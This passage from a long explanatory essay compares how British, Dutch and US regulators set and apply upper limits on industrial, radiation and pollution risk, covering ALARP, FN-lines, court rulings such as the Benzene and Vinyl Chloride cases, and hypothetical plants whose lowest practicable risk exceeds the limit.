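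Lewis found that regulators' upper lines differed by a factor of more than 100, and that a small sample of companies' own lines varied about as widely. Where no regulator has set a line, he suggests a company ask how often large accidents could happen before they threatened its survival. His imaginary company could withstand an accident with ten or more deaths every 10 years and one with a hundred or more every 300 years, which gives a slope of about minus 1.5. This limit reflects the company's interests, and its neighbours might well want a lower one.

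The British line has also been weaker in practice than the word "intolerable" implies. The circular called risks above it "uncomfortably high", and HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE instead asked operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily and to look for safer processes when replacing old plant.

### Justification, optimisation and dose limits in radiation protection

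In radiation protection, the decision has three steps. They come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of scientists whose recommendations most countries follow in their laws.

1. *Justification.* The authorities decide whether a use of radiation does more good than harm. European law, for example, forbids adding radioactive material to toys or cosmetics, however small the dose.
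2. *Optimisation.* The operator keeps doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), the international counterpart of ALARP.
3. *Dose limits.* No one may receive more than a fixed total from regulated sources. Patients are exempt, because the person who receives the dose also gets the benefit.

In Britain the yearly limits are 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 for the public. At 5% per sievert, a worker at the limit runs a risk of

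0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

which is the 1 in 1,000 that HSE tolerates for workers generally. A member of the public at the limit runs a risk of 1 in 20,000, half of what HSE tolerates from a large plant. These cancers usually appear decades after the exposure. HSE estimates that each fatal one typically costs about 15 years of life, compared with 35 for a fatal accident.

The limits depend on what scientists know about harm. British law used to allow workers 50 millisieverts a year. When the ICRP concluded that radiation was more dangerous than it had thought, official guidance lowered the figure to 20, according to HSE. The reduction reflected a higher estimate of the risk from the same dose, not better shielding.

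When justification is a separate step, someone has to decide openly whether the activity is worth having. HSE's framework includes the benefits in the meaning of "tolerable", and nobody has to decide on them separately. HSE acknowledged this in its nuclear document, which left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

Separate steps are also easier to remove one at a time. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally proposed to abandon ALARA, which would remove optimisation but keep the dose limits. The NRC argues that ALARA relies on a model in which even tiny doses carry some risk, and that this can make operators too cautious at low doses. Fortune (2026) reports that operators would instead have to take set precautions that become more rigorous as doses approach the limit. The limit for American workers is 5 rem a year, according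 to the American Institute of Physics. That is 50 millisieverts, or a yearly risk of 1 in 400 at 5% per sievert. An operator that took the set precautions could lawfully leave a worker's dose just below the limit, even if a cheap measure would halve that dose.

### The Dutch limit on risk at a location

Dutch planning law applies its limit to places. Location risk is the yearly chance that an accident would kill someone who stayed unprotected at a given spot all year. Engineers calculate it around a plant and join the points of equal risk into a contour, like a height line on a map. Planning authorities must not allow most homes, schools or hospitals inside the one-in-a-million contour, or license a plant whose contour would include them.

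The Dutch government based the figure in the 1980s on the death rate of children in their early teens, which was the lowest of any age group at about 1 in 10,000 a year. It decided that a dangerous plant should add no more than 1% to that rate, or one in a million a year. A plant at the British limit could double such a child's risk of dying in a given year.

The Dutch limit is a hundred times lower than the British one, but the two apply to different decisions. HSE's advice to planning authorities is a closer equivalent to the Dutch limit. HSE advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant where the yearly risk is above 10 in a million, does not object below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. It can be stricter here because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering an existing plant. HSE's planning figures also refer to the chance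 of a "dangerous dose", which would kill vulnerable people but only injure or distress most others. The main remaining difference is that HSE only advises, while the Dutch limit binds the authorities.

A location limit doesn't account for how many people are at the location. In HSE's example of a supermarket near a chemical plant, each shopper is there so briefly that the individual risk is very small, but an accident during opening hours would be a disaster. HSE therefore treats a shop with 100 people in it at peak times like a development of ten houses. Dutch authorities have used an FN-line with a slope of minus two as a guide for crowds. It allowed an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, while the British line allows one in 1,000 years. Lewis considers the Dutch line so restrictive that he questions its merits.

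### Confusing individual and societal limits

Setting a limit is not enough, because operators often check against it wrongly. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe errors they have met as consultants to hazardous industries. Their paper shows how checks fail but does not count how often each error occurs.

An individual limit stays the same however many people are exposed. The number of victims matters only for the societal limit. If the individual limit is 1 in 100,000 and ten people each run exactly that risk, none of them is over the limit. One assessor mistakenly reasoned that the limit for ten people must be one in a million.

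A related error is to compare the frequency of an accident with an individual limit. If an accident kills one of six operators who take turns at the same job, each operator's risk is only a sixth of the accident's frequency. The general formula is

individual risk = (deaths per accident × accident frequency) ÷ number of people who share the exposure.

Stanley and colleagues apply this calculation to an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. Each technician faces a higher risk than each operator, even though more operators die, because 30 operators share the shifts and there are only eight technicians. An operator's risk of dying in this accident is 6/30, or 20%, of the accident's frequency, and a technician's is 4/8, or 50%.

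Checking only one kind of limit can also hide a breach of the other. The invented plant exposes each of its 400 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, which is within the individual limit of 1 in 10,000. But if a single accident would kill all 400, the plant exceeds the societal limit by a factor of two, because the FN-line allows such an accident only once in 40,000 years. The £50,000 alarm would bring the plant within both limits by reducing the risk to 1 in 100,000.

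### Checking one accident against a limit for all of them

HSE's limits apply to the total risk from a plant or site. The individual limit for the public covers everything that could go wrong at a plant. The societal criterion applies to a "single major industrial activity", which HSE defines as everything one company controls at a site. If each part of a site were assessed separately, an operator could meet the limits by dividing the site into smaller units.

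Many assessments nevertheless cover one accident at a time. In layer of protection analysis, a common method in the chemical industry, engineers estimate how often something will start to go wrong, multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. Suppose a site has ten possible accidents, each of which would kill ten people and has a frequency of 1 in 2,000 a year. Each is within the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for ten deaths, but together they have a frequency of 1 in 200, five times the limit.

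The usual remedy is to make the target for a single accident ten times stricter than the limit for the whole site, assuming that about ten similar accidents could happen there. Stanley and colleagues accept this as a rough rule that will not suit every site. For an accident that kills ten people at an existing plant, they start from the limit of 1 in 1,000. They divide it by ten to aim for the middle of the tolerable region, and by ten again to allow for other accidents, which gives a target of 1 in 100,000. For a new plant, they recommend 1 in 1,000,000.

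Nuclear inspectors have used a similar rule. HSE wanted the total chance of a particular serious release to be no more than one in a million per reactor per year, and no single sequence of faults to contribute more than one in 10 million. It also pointed out that any reactor in a national programme could have the accident, so their combined risk matters as well as the risk from each one.

Companies choose their own targets for single accidents, and Stanley and colleagues report that the targets for similar plants sometimes differ by orders of magnitude. A target that is too lenient leaves people underprotected, and one that is too strict may lead the company to buy an expensive safety system it does not need. They have also seen assessments in which several mistakes cancelled out and the answer was roughly right by luck.

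### Reading an uncertain estimate as exact

Inspectors can check a radiation dose limit against readings from the personal dosemeters that radiation workers wear. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year can't be measured at a single plant, so engineers have to calculate it, and the result can look more precise than it is.

HSE gives a simplified example. The pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut the reactor down fails once in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year for both failures together. But this is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one pump failure in 1,000 comes from an electrical fault that also disables the shutdown system. The frequency would then be at least

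1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,

or a hundred times the first estimate. To guard against this, assessors ask for backup systems that work in different ways, such as one pump driven by electricity and another by steam.

Human error and software are even harder to quantify. The first edition of the nuclear document estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year, then raised the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for factors that nobody could calculate. For software, HSE said in 1992 that nobody could justify claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. It insisted that a computerised shutdown system have a simpler, hardwired backup.

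HSE warned against taking a figure such as one in a million literally. It means only that an accident is about a hundred times less likely than familiar dangers such as death on the road. Lewis adds that results vary because assessors leave out hazards and make arithmetical mistakes, and because the data are uncertain.

An estimate therefore shows that a plant is within the limit only if it falls below the limit by more than the likely error. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, a plant with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 might have a true risk anywhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000. To be confident of meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000, its operator would need an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, the same figure Barnes wanted for Hinkley Point C.

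## How statutes make safety depend on feasibility or exclude it

HSE's upper limits are policy, so British courts have rarely had to decide whether an operator can escape one by proving that nobody could meet it. American limits more often come from statutes, or from regulations made under them, and companies and campaigners have often sued over the wording. Between 1976 and 2001, US courts decided which wordings let a regulator consider cost and technology.

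### The Delaney Clause

The strictest wording concerns chemicals that cause cancer. The three Delaney Clauses cover food additives, colour additives and drugs for farm animals. The colour clause, enacted in 1960, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a dye that it has found "to induce cancer in man or animal". For every other danger, the FDA can weigh factors such as how much of the dye people will probably absorb.

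In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, under which courts may assume that a law does not apply to trifles, and proposed to use it for any lifetime risk below one in a million. This was a recent change of practice. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, by the FDA's former chief counsel, Cooper, describes how the agency had grown steadily more confident in numerical risk estimates.

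The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to US regulators, ruled "with some reluctance" against the FDA. It agreed that the risks were tiny. Eating one peanut containing the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days would be nine times as risky as the red dye. But the court held that once the FDA had found that a dye caused cancer in animals, it had no discretion under the clause to approve it.

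The court also found reasons why Congress might have wanted such a rigid rule. In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, had testified that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. Legislators also thought the public would lose little from a ban, because dyes had only cosmetic value. Flemming had promised to ask Congress for more discretion if the science improved, and the court told the FDA to do the same.

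Whether the risks were really trifling depends on how one counts them. If all 240 million or so Americans of the time had run the worst-case risk, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been

240 million ÷ 19 billion = 0.013

for the orange dye, and about 27 for the red one. The true figure for the red dye was probably far lower, because the scientists had made cautious assumptions and many people never used it. Still, 27 cancers is a high price for a shade of lipstick.

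The FDA refused to approve the red dye the following year, in *Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of D&C Red No. 19* (1988). Such a refusal does not always make people safer. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that a manufacturer who cannot use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer may legally switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other harm. The court saw no sign that anyone had raised this possibility with Congress.

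### Air quality standards that ignore cost

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets an absolute limit on the concentration of each common pollutant in the air that people breathe, and each state writes a plan to meet it. The 1970 version of the Act required states to meet the health standards "as expeditiously as practicable but . . . in no case later than three years".

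The electricity company for St Louis ran three coal-fired power stations that emitted more sulphur dioxide than Missouri's plan allowed. The state had granted it one-year exemptions. In 1974, after two had expired, EPA notified the company that it was violating the plan. The company replied that compliance had become technically and economically impossible, and asked the courts to review EPA's approval of the plan.

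The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Under the Act, EPA "shall approve" any plan that meets eight listed criteria, and feasibility is not among them. The company could not rely on the word "practicable" either, because the three-year deadline left no room for claims of impossibility and a state could choose to move faster than was practicable. The Court described the Act's requirements as having a "technology-forcing character", meaning that Congress wanted companies to develop controls that seemed out of reach at the time. A state could even choose to lose an industry that could not clean up.

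The ruling was less drastic in practice. The company could not use infeasibility to overturn the plan, but it could still ask Missouri for another exemption if the region as a whole met the national standards. EPA could extend the deadline by two years at the governor's request, or postpone it by a year for a plant essential to national security or public health. It could also order a polluter to comply within a "reasonable" time instead of prosecuting. Justice Powell, who agreed with the result, worried that shutting off a city's electricity might harm public health more than the dirty air did.

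A quarter of a century later, industry groups and three states challenged the standards themselves, after EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997. The Act requires limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the challengers argued that these words allowed EPA to consider the cost of compliance. They said that if a strict standard closed whole industries, the resulting unemployment and poverty would damage health too.

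In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted that the economic cost of strict air quality limits could itself harm health, but held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets those limits under the Clean Air Act. Many other parts of the Act expressly mention cost, so the court refused to read it into a section that does not. Congress had also addressed this danger to health by allowing EPA to postpone deadlines for essential plants. States can still consider cost when they decide which polluters must make which reductions.

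The challengers also argued that Congress had given EPA so much freedom that the agency was in effect writing the law. The court disagreed and held that Congress need not specify how much harm is too much. This matters because EPA treated ozone as a pollutant with no known safe level, and a limit of zero was impossible, so the agency had to choose a number that the statute did not supply. Justice Breyer added in a separate opinion that EPA could consider how much risk the public ordinarily tolerates.

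A statute that does not mention cost does not always exclude it. In *Regulating Risks after ATA* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that *Whitman* left intact lower-court decisions that allow agencies to consider cost unless Congress has clearly forbidden it. The Supreme Court went further in 2015, when it held that EPA had to consider cost before finding it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate mercury from power stations under a different section of the same Act.

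### "To the extent feasible" in the workplace

The main American duty that depends on feasibility is in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. For toxic substances, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers serious damage to health, even if exposed throughout their working life.

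In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1, according to *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* in the Environmental Law Reporter. OSHA reasoned that nobody had found a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, so it should choose the lowest level that industry could achieve. A federal appeals court annulled the new limit. It concluded, as the Supreme Court later recounted, that the Act did not let OSHA pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs".

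The Supreme Court also ruled against OSHA in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, but the lead opinion rested on a different point. The Act defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". According to the opinion, this means OSHA must first show that workers face a *significant* risk under the existing rules. A 1 in a billion chance of death would clearly be too small, while a reasonable person might well consider 1 in 1,000 significant. OSHA had assumed that less benzene was always better and had not estimated how many lives its lower exposure limit would save.

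The duty to do what is feasible therefore starts only above a certain level of risk. OSHA did not reissue the 1 ppm limit until 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. In 1985 it applied the same test to dust in cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended regular health checks. But according to a Justice Department brief, OSHA concluded that it did not have enough evidence that the dust posed a significant risk which lower exposure limits would substantially reduce.

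The Benzene case left open whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court answered that question a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Textile companies were challenging a limit on cotton dust, which causes the disabling lung disease byssinosis. They argued that OSHA had to show that the limit's health benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its cost. OSHA and the trade unions replied that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits when it wrote the Act.

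The Supreme Court sided with OSHA on this point. It held that "feasible" has its ordinary meaning of capable of being done. Congress had put workers' health above every other consideration except those that would make the protection unachievable, and a cost-benefit test would often stop OSHA well short of what was achievable. When Congress wanted agencies to compare costs with benefits in other statutes, it had said so.

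The *Donovan* reading can let OSHA require much more spending than a cost-benefit test would. Suppose ventilation would cost an industry $50 million a year and prevent one death a year, and the government values a statistical life at $10 million. The cost is five times the benefit, so a cost-benefit test would reject the ventilation. Under *Donovan*, OSHA can require it if the equipment exists, the industry can afford it and the risk is significant.

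A feasibility test can also require less than a cost-benefit test. A struggling industry might be able to prevent three deaths a year for $5 million. If the benefit is worth $30 million, a cost-benefit test would require the spending, as would the British test. But if spending $5 million would bankrupt the whole industry, the measure is not economically feasible and OSHA cannot require it. Courts have judged affordability for an industry as a whole, so a single failing company has no such defence. Workers in a poor industry may still get less protection than those in a rich one.

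### Vinyl chloride and the two-step design

A third kind of wording led the courts to combine the two models. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, as Congress wrote it in 1970, required EPA to limit especially dangerous air pollutants to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Most of these pollutants cause cancer. EPA assumed that any amount of a carcinogen in the air carried some risk, so if "safety" meant no risk, the only lawful limit was zero.

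EPA faced this problem with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. It estimated that uncontrolled plants were causing up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. A limit of zero might have closed the industry. EPA instead required the best available control technology wherever the cost of closure would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk. The 1976 standard was meant to cut emissions by 95%, which would leave at most about one cancer a year.

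An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing stricter limits in 1977, with zero emissions as an eventual goal. EPA took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985, saying that no better technology had been proven and that some of the costs were unreasonable. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) then sued.

The D.C. Circuit rejected both sides' readings of the statute in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), known as the Vinyl Chloride decision. NRDC wanted a limit of zero for every pollutant without a known safe level. The court thought Congress could not have meant to abolish steelmaking, oil refining and coal-fired electricity without a single legislator mentioning it. But EPA's approach made the standard depend entirely on technology. When the judges asked at the hearing about a pollutant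 known to cause harm at 100 ppm, EPA's lawyer said the agency could set the limit at 99 ppm if the cost of going lower would be grossly excessive.

The court replaced this with two steps. EPA must first decide what level of risk is "safe" or acceptable, looking only at health. A safe level can carry some risk, and EPA should consider what risks people accept "in the world in which we live". If it finds that no level above zero is acceptable, the limit must be zero. EPA may then consider cost and technology, but only to make the standard stricter than the safe level. This second step provides the "ample margin", which allows for what scientists do not yet know.

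The Vinyl Chloride decision ended an EPA rule that let a plant keep its emissions at the lowest practicable level even where that was above the safe level.

### The benzene rule of 1989

The court left EPA to choose how to decide what was safe. EPA had asked to reconsider its benzene rules, and it used them to develop a method. It proposed four alternatives for the first step. One was to judge all the evidence in each case. The others were fixed limits: one cancer case a year nationwide, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, or a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. Most commenters preferred either the case-by-case approach or the strictest limit.

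EPA combined the two approaches in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989). In the first step, it presumes that a cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 to the most exposed person is acceptable, then considers other evidence such as the total number of cancers. In the second, it tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

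This 1 in 10,000 is much stricter than the British limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE's limit is the chance of being killed in a single year, whereas EPA's is the chance of getting cancer after breathing the highest outdoor concentration day and night for 70 years. Spread evenly over those 70 years, EPA's limit is a risk of 1 in 700,000 a year.

EPA applied the method to four sources of benzene. The table shows the cost of the next most effective control, which EPA rejected in each case. The last column is calculated from EPA's estimates, in 1988 dollars.

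| Source | Highest lifetime risk under the rule | Cancers a year nationwide | Yearly cost of next control | Cost per cancer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | 0.003 | $0.2 million | about $100 million |
| Storage vessels | 3 in 100,000 | 0.04 | $1.3 million | about $130 million |
| Coke by-product plants | 2 in 10,000 | 0.05 | $8.8 million | about $440 million |
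| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $75 million | at least $375 million |

These figures make EPA's second step look reasonable. The first step is harder to defend, because EPA passed two of the four sources even though their estimated risks were above the presumptive limit, one by a factor of six. EPA believed its emission estimates were too high and the true risks were comparable to 1 in 10,000. It had recent evidence that companies had reduced their leaks, but admitted it could not yet calculate a better figure. EPA had also said from the start that the limit was not "a rigid line".

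Cost may also have indirectly influenced the figure of 1 in 10,000. EPA defended that figure partly on the grounds that many of its earlier decisions had kept risks to about that level or lower. It had considered cost and feasibility in some of its section 112 decisions before the Vinyl Chloride decision.

### Section 112(f)

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990 and reversed the order of the steps. EPA now first sets technology standards for each industry, based on what the better-controlled plants achieve, and within eight years it must examine the risk that remains. Section 112(f) requires a further standard if one is needed to provide an "ample margin of safety", and Congress expressly preserved EPA's 1989 interpretation of those words. According to the Congressional Research Service, the risk review applies to major sources of pollution but not to smaller ones regulated under a more lenient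 technology standard.

The section also requires EPA to set a standard under 112(f) if the technology standards leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. Environmental groups took that figure as a target. Casebriefsco's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* explains that EPA treated it only as a trigger for a review, and kept its existing standards for a large group of chemical plants because nobody near them faced a risk above 100 in a million, the level it presumes acceptable. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2008, so EPA must review a risk that reaches one in a million but need not reduce it below that level.

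Even a standard set under 112(f) has exceptions. EPA can give an existing plant up to two years to install controls. The president can exempt any plant for two years at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires the plant to keep running. In 2025 President Trump used this power for coal-fired power stations, chemical plants and plants in several other industries.

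### Which rules still stand

Most of this law survives, though Congress has softened parts of it. In 1996 it removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause for food and replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The Delaney clauses still apply to dyes and other additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on them to withdraw its approval of Red No. 3 in food, although it said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using it.

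The three-year deadline in *Union Electric* no longer applies. Since 1990, areas with the worst ozone pollution have had up to 20 years to meet the standard. Under *Whitman*, EPA still cannot consider cost when it sets the standards. Section 112, with its two-step design, was still in the U.S. Code in February 2026. OSHA must still show that a risk is significant and that its limits are feasible.

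The D.C. Circuit's two 1987 decisions assumed that judges should defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop doing so, but added that earlier rulings based on such deference remain binding. *Public Citizen v. Young* should stand in any case, because the D.C. Circuit found the Delaney Clause clear. All the Supreme Court decisions described here appear to remain in force as of December 2026.

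### Does absolute wording protect people better?

The American record gives several reasons to doubt that a law which ignores cost must protect people better than one that takes it into account.

A regulator may avoid setting a limit that would do great economic damage. Congress passed section 112 in 1970. By 1986, according to a footnote in the D.C. Circuit's decision, EPA had listed only eight pollutants under it. In 1990 Congress named 189 pollutants and told EPA to begin with technology standards, and regulation then spread much faster. This suggests that the change of standard helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the new law also set deadlines and took the choice of pollutants away from EPA. A feasibility-based duty doesn't guarantee speed either. OSHA acknowledges that most of its exposure limits date from shortly after 1970 and that many are inadequate. It has to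 prove both significant risk and feasibility for each new limit, which takes years.

Regulators have also delayed decisions under absolute rules. In 1960 Congress let existing dyes stay on the market for two and a half years while manufacturers tested them, and allowed the FDA to extend that period. Twenty-five years later, the FDA was still postponing the deadline for nine dyes (*Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates*, 1985). It banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat studies, but took another 35 years to ban it from food under a nearly identical clause.

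Absolute wording can also make a regulator's discretion harder to see. When scientists found a carcinogenic impurity in another dye, Green No. 5, the FDA approved the dye anyway because tests of the dye as a whole had not shown cancer. A federal appeals court agreed. EPA can't openly consider cost when it sets clean air standards, but it decides how much protection is "requisite", and outsiders can't be sure whether cost affected that decision. When a regulator must publish a cost-benefit analysis, outsiders can at least see its reasoning and challenge it.

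Supporters of absolute limits reply that what is feasible depends partly on the law. A company that only has to use the best available controls has little reason to invent better ones, since it would then have to use those too, while a company that must close unless it finds a solution has a strong reason to look for one. The Senate made a similar argument in 1970.

In the best-known example, Congress also ordered car manufacturers in 1970 to cut two of the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within about five years. The manufacturers said they couldn't, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The order worked, although EPA and Congress postponed the deadlines several times and manufacturers didn't achieve the full reductions until about 1981.

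A limit can force new technology even when it takes feasibility into account. In 1974 OSHA restricted workers' exposure to vinyl chloride to 1 ppm under its feasibility-based duty. Manufacturers called this impossible. A court upheld the limit because OSHA could require companies to develop controls they did not yet have, and the industry soon complied. The limit forced new technology because OSHA judged feasibility by what engineers could probably achieve, not by what they had already installed. Technology can also improve for reasons unrelated to exposure limits. By 1989 every American maker of the chemical maleic anhydride had stopped using benzene because butane was cheaper.

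The benzene rule is a useful test of how much the absolute part of a law adds. The emission controls for coke by-product plants reduced the highest individual risk 35-fold, from 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that EPA expected the new rules as a whole to cut benzene emissions by 20,000 tons within two years. These gains were partly due to the Vinyl Chloride decision, which made EPA reconsider sources it had previously declined to regulate. But EPA did not demand more than available technology could deliver from any of the four sources. Where its estimates exceeded the presumptive limit, it questioned the estimates and let the plants keep operating.

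## What to do when the lowest practicable risk is still above the limit

A regulator can sometimes dispute the risk estimate, as EPA did with benzene, but in other cases everyone accepts that the risk is above the limit and that the operator has already done everything reasonably practicable. The options then depend on whether spending more money would reduce the risk.

### Three plants and one limit

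Three hypothetical plants each have 400 neighbours and 20 years left to run. The limit on each neighbour's yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000.

At plant A, the lowest practicable risk is 1 in 50,000, which is well within the limit, so the plant can run once the operator has taken the reasonably practicable precautions.

At plant B, the practicable minimum is 1 in 4,000 but the technical minimum is 1 in 20,000. The difference is a sealed concrete building around the whole process, which would cost £60 million. Over 20 years it would prevent an average of

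400 × (1/4,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 1.6 deaths.

At £2 million per statistical life, that is worth £3.2 million, so the building costs about 19 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would not have to spend more than £32 million. The limit still requires the operator to put up the building or close.

The operator of plant C has taken every measure known to engineers, but the risk is still 1 in 2,000, and no amount of spending will bring it within the limit. The chemical plant described earlier is a milder case, since its risk would have stayed at 1 in 5,000 even with its tanks underground.

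| Plant | Practicable minimum | Technical minimum | ALARP alone | ALARP and a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 or lower | Runs | Runs |
| B | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Runs at 1 in 4,000 | Spends the £60 million or closes |
| C | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Runs at 1 in 2,000 | Closes |

If the ALARP test were the only rule, all three plants could run, because a risk is ALARP once nobody can identify another reasonable measure. Closing plant C could count as a measure, but ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors published in October 2025, lets operators count lost profit as part of the sacrifice. Closing the plant would prevent 400 × 1/2,000 = 0.2 deaths a year, which is worth £400,000. Even with a factor of 10, the operator could refuse to close if the plant made more than £4 million a year. On this reasoning,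 a more profitable plant may impose more risk on its neighbours.

### What British regulators say about plants B and C

HSE expects the operator of plant B to pay for reducing the risk. Its withdrawn circular on major hazards said that an operator in the intolerable region must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost", and that cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion do not apply there. ONR is slightly less strict. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) says that the disproportion should be "very high" before an operator above the limit can refuse a measure. ONR also assumes that such an operator will very probably find further improvements that are reasonably practicable. Neither regulator lets a company leave out a measure because the company cannot afford it.

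This policy affects whether plant B can exist, because the lowest practicable risk depends on the disproportion factor. If the factor has no maximum when the risk is above the limit, the £60 million building is reasonably practicable by definition, and plant B's lowest practicable risk is 1 in 20,000. With a factor of 10, the operator may stop reducing the risk at 1 in 4,000.

The courts have not settled which is right, and the test in *Edwards* contains no limit. The factor of 10 comes from the evidence of John Locke, a former director general of HSE, to the Sizewell B inquiry. According to ONR's guide, he suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, and for the public a factor of about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is higher. If the government's promised definition of gross disproportion fixed the factor at 10 for every level of risk, the operator of plant B could lawfully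 refuse to put up the building.

For plant C, HSE's starting point is a ban. HSE says it would consider banning an activity when no option reduces the risk to a tolerable level, and that such cases are rare. It describes two situations where this happens. In one, the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident that any reasonable measure would work. In the other, experts think the controls are adequate but the public, through its democratic institutions, does not.

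### The exception for extraordinary circumstances

All the British versions of the framework allow exceptions. HSE allows an activity in the top region to continue for "exceptional reasons", the standard diagram reproduced by Lewis includes the words "save in extraordinary circumstances", and ONR asks whether there are "exceptional circumstances". None of them defines the phrase it uses.

HSE's wording also seems inconsistent. HSE describes a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity, but allows exceptional reasons for keeping it. If a large enough benefit counted as an exceptional reason, the limit would be just a cost-benefit test with a higher threshold.

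The examples suggest a narrower meaning. HSE mentions emergency services, whose staff may briefly face an intolerable risk while saving lives. It also says that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace. ONR's main example is a store of hazardous material that would be no safer if it were shut down. In its guide for inspectors, ONR expects an operator to stop if the risk is intolerable, "unless there is no safer alternative".

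ONR's version is the easiest to defend because it excuses an operator only when stopping would be at least as dangerous as continuing. Plant C would not qualify, however valuable its product, because closing it would remove the risk. HSE's reference to war is much looser, since a government could describe many things as a national emergency.

### The legal status of the limit

The upper limits are policy rather than law, except for the radiation dose limits, which regulation 12 of the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 imposes on every employer. ONR says that no other legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable.

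The operator of plant C therefore commits no offence under the 1974 Act merely by running it. ONR accepts that a risk can be unacceptable even when the operator has met its legal duty.

ONR still treats exceeding the limit as a strong sign that the operator has missed something, and in court the operator would have to prove otherwise. But the operator of plant C can do that if it has taken every known measure.

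The regulator then has to rely on its other powers. Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice to stop it. An improvement notice requires the inspector to find a breach of the law, but a prohibition notice does not, so it could close plant C. The operator could appeal to an employment tribunal and argue that a policy figure is no reason to close a plant that complies with the law, and the Act contains no figure for the tribunal to apply instead.

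Licensing puts the regulator in a stronger position because the operator needs permission before it starts. Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence. ONR's policy is that a new nuclear facility should at least meet ONR's upper limits, including a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk that accidents pose to any person off the site. If plant C were a proposed reactor, ONR could refuse permission and the neighbours would never face the risk. Once a site is running, ONR can order work to stop under the conditions of its licence.

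ONR can also use this discretion to permit an activity whose risk is not yet ALARP if the shortfall is small, or if a delay would increase the danger at another company's site. It will let an existing plant keep operating above a limit set only by policy if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR also expects a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable.

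ONR does not weigh national needs such as "keeping the lights on" or cutting carbon emissions, because it believes it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge. If the argument for running plant C is that the country needs its product, ministers or Parliament must decide whether it runs. The government plans to let ONR consider growth, climate and national security, which would give the regulator part of that decision.

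### The choices at plant C

The simplest choice is to stop. Stopping costs least before a plant is built, which is one reason regulators apply their limits more strictly to new plants than to old ones.

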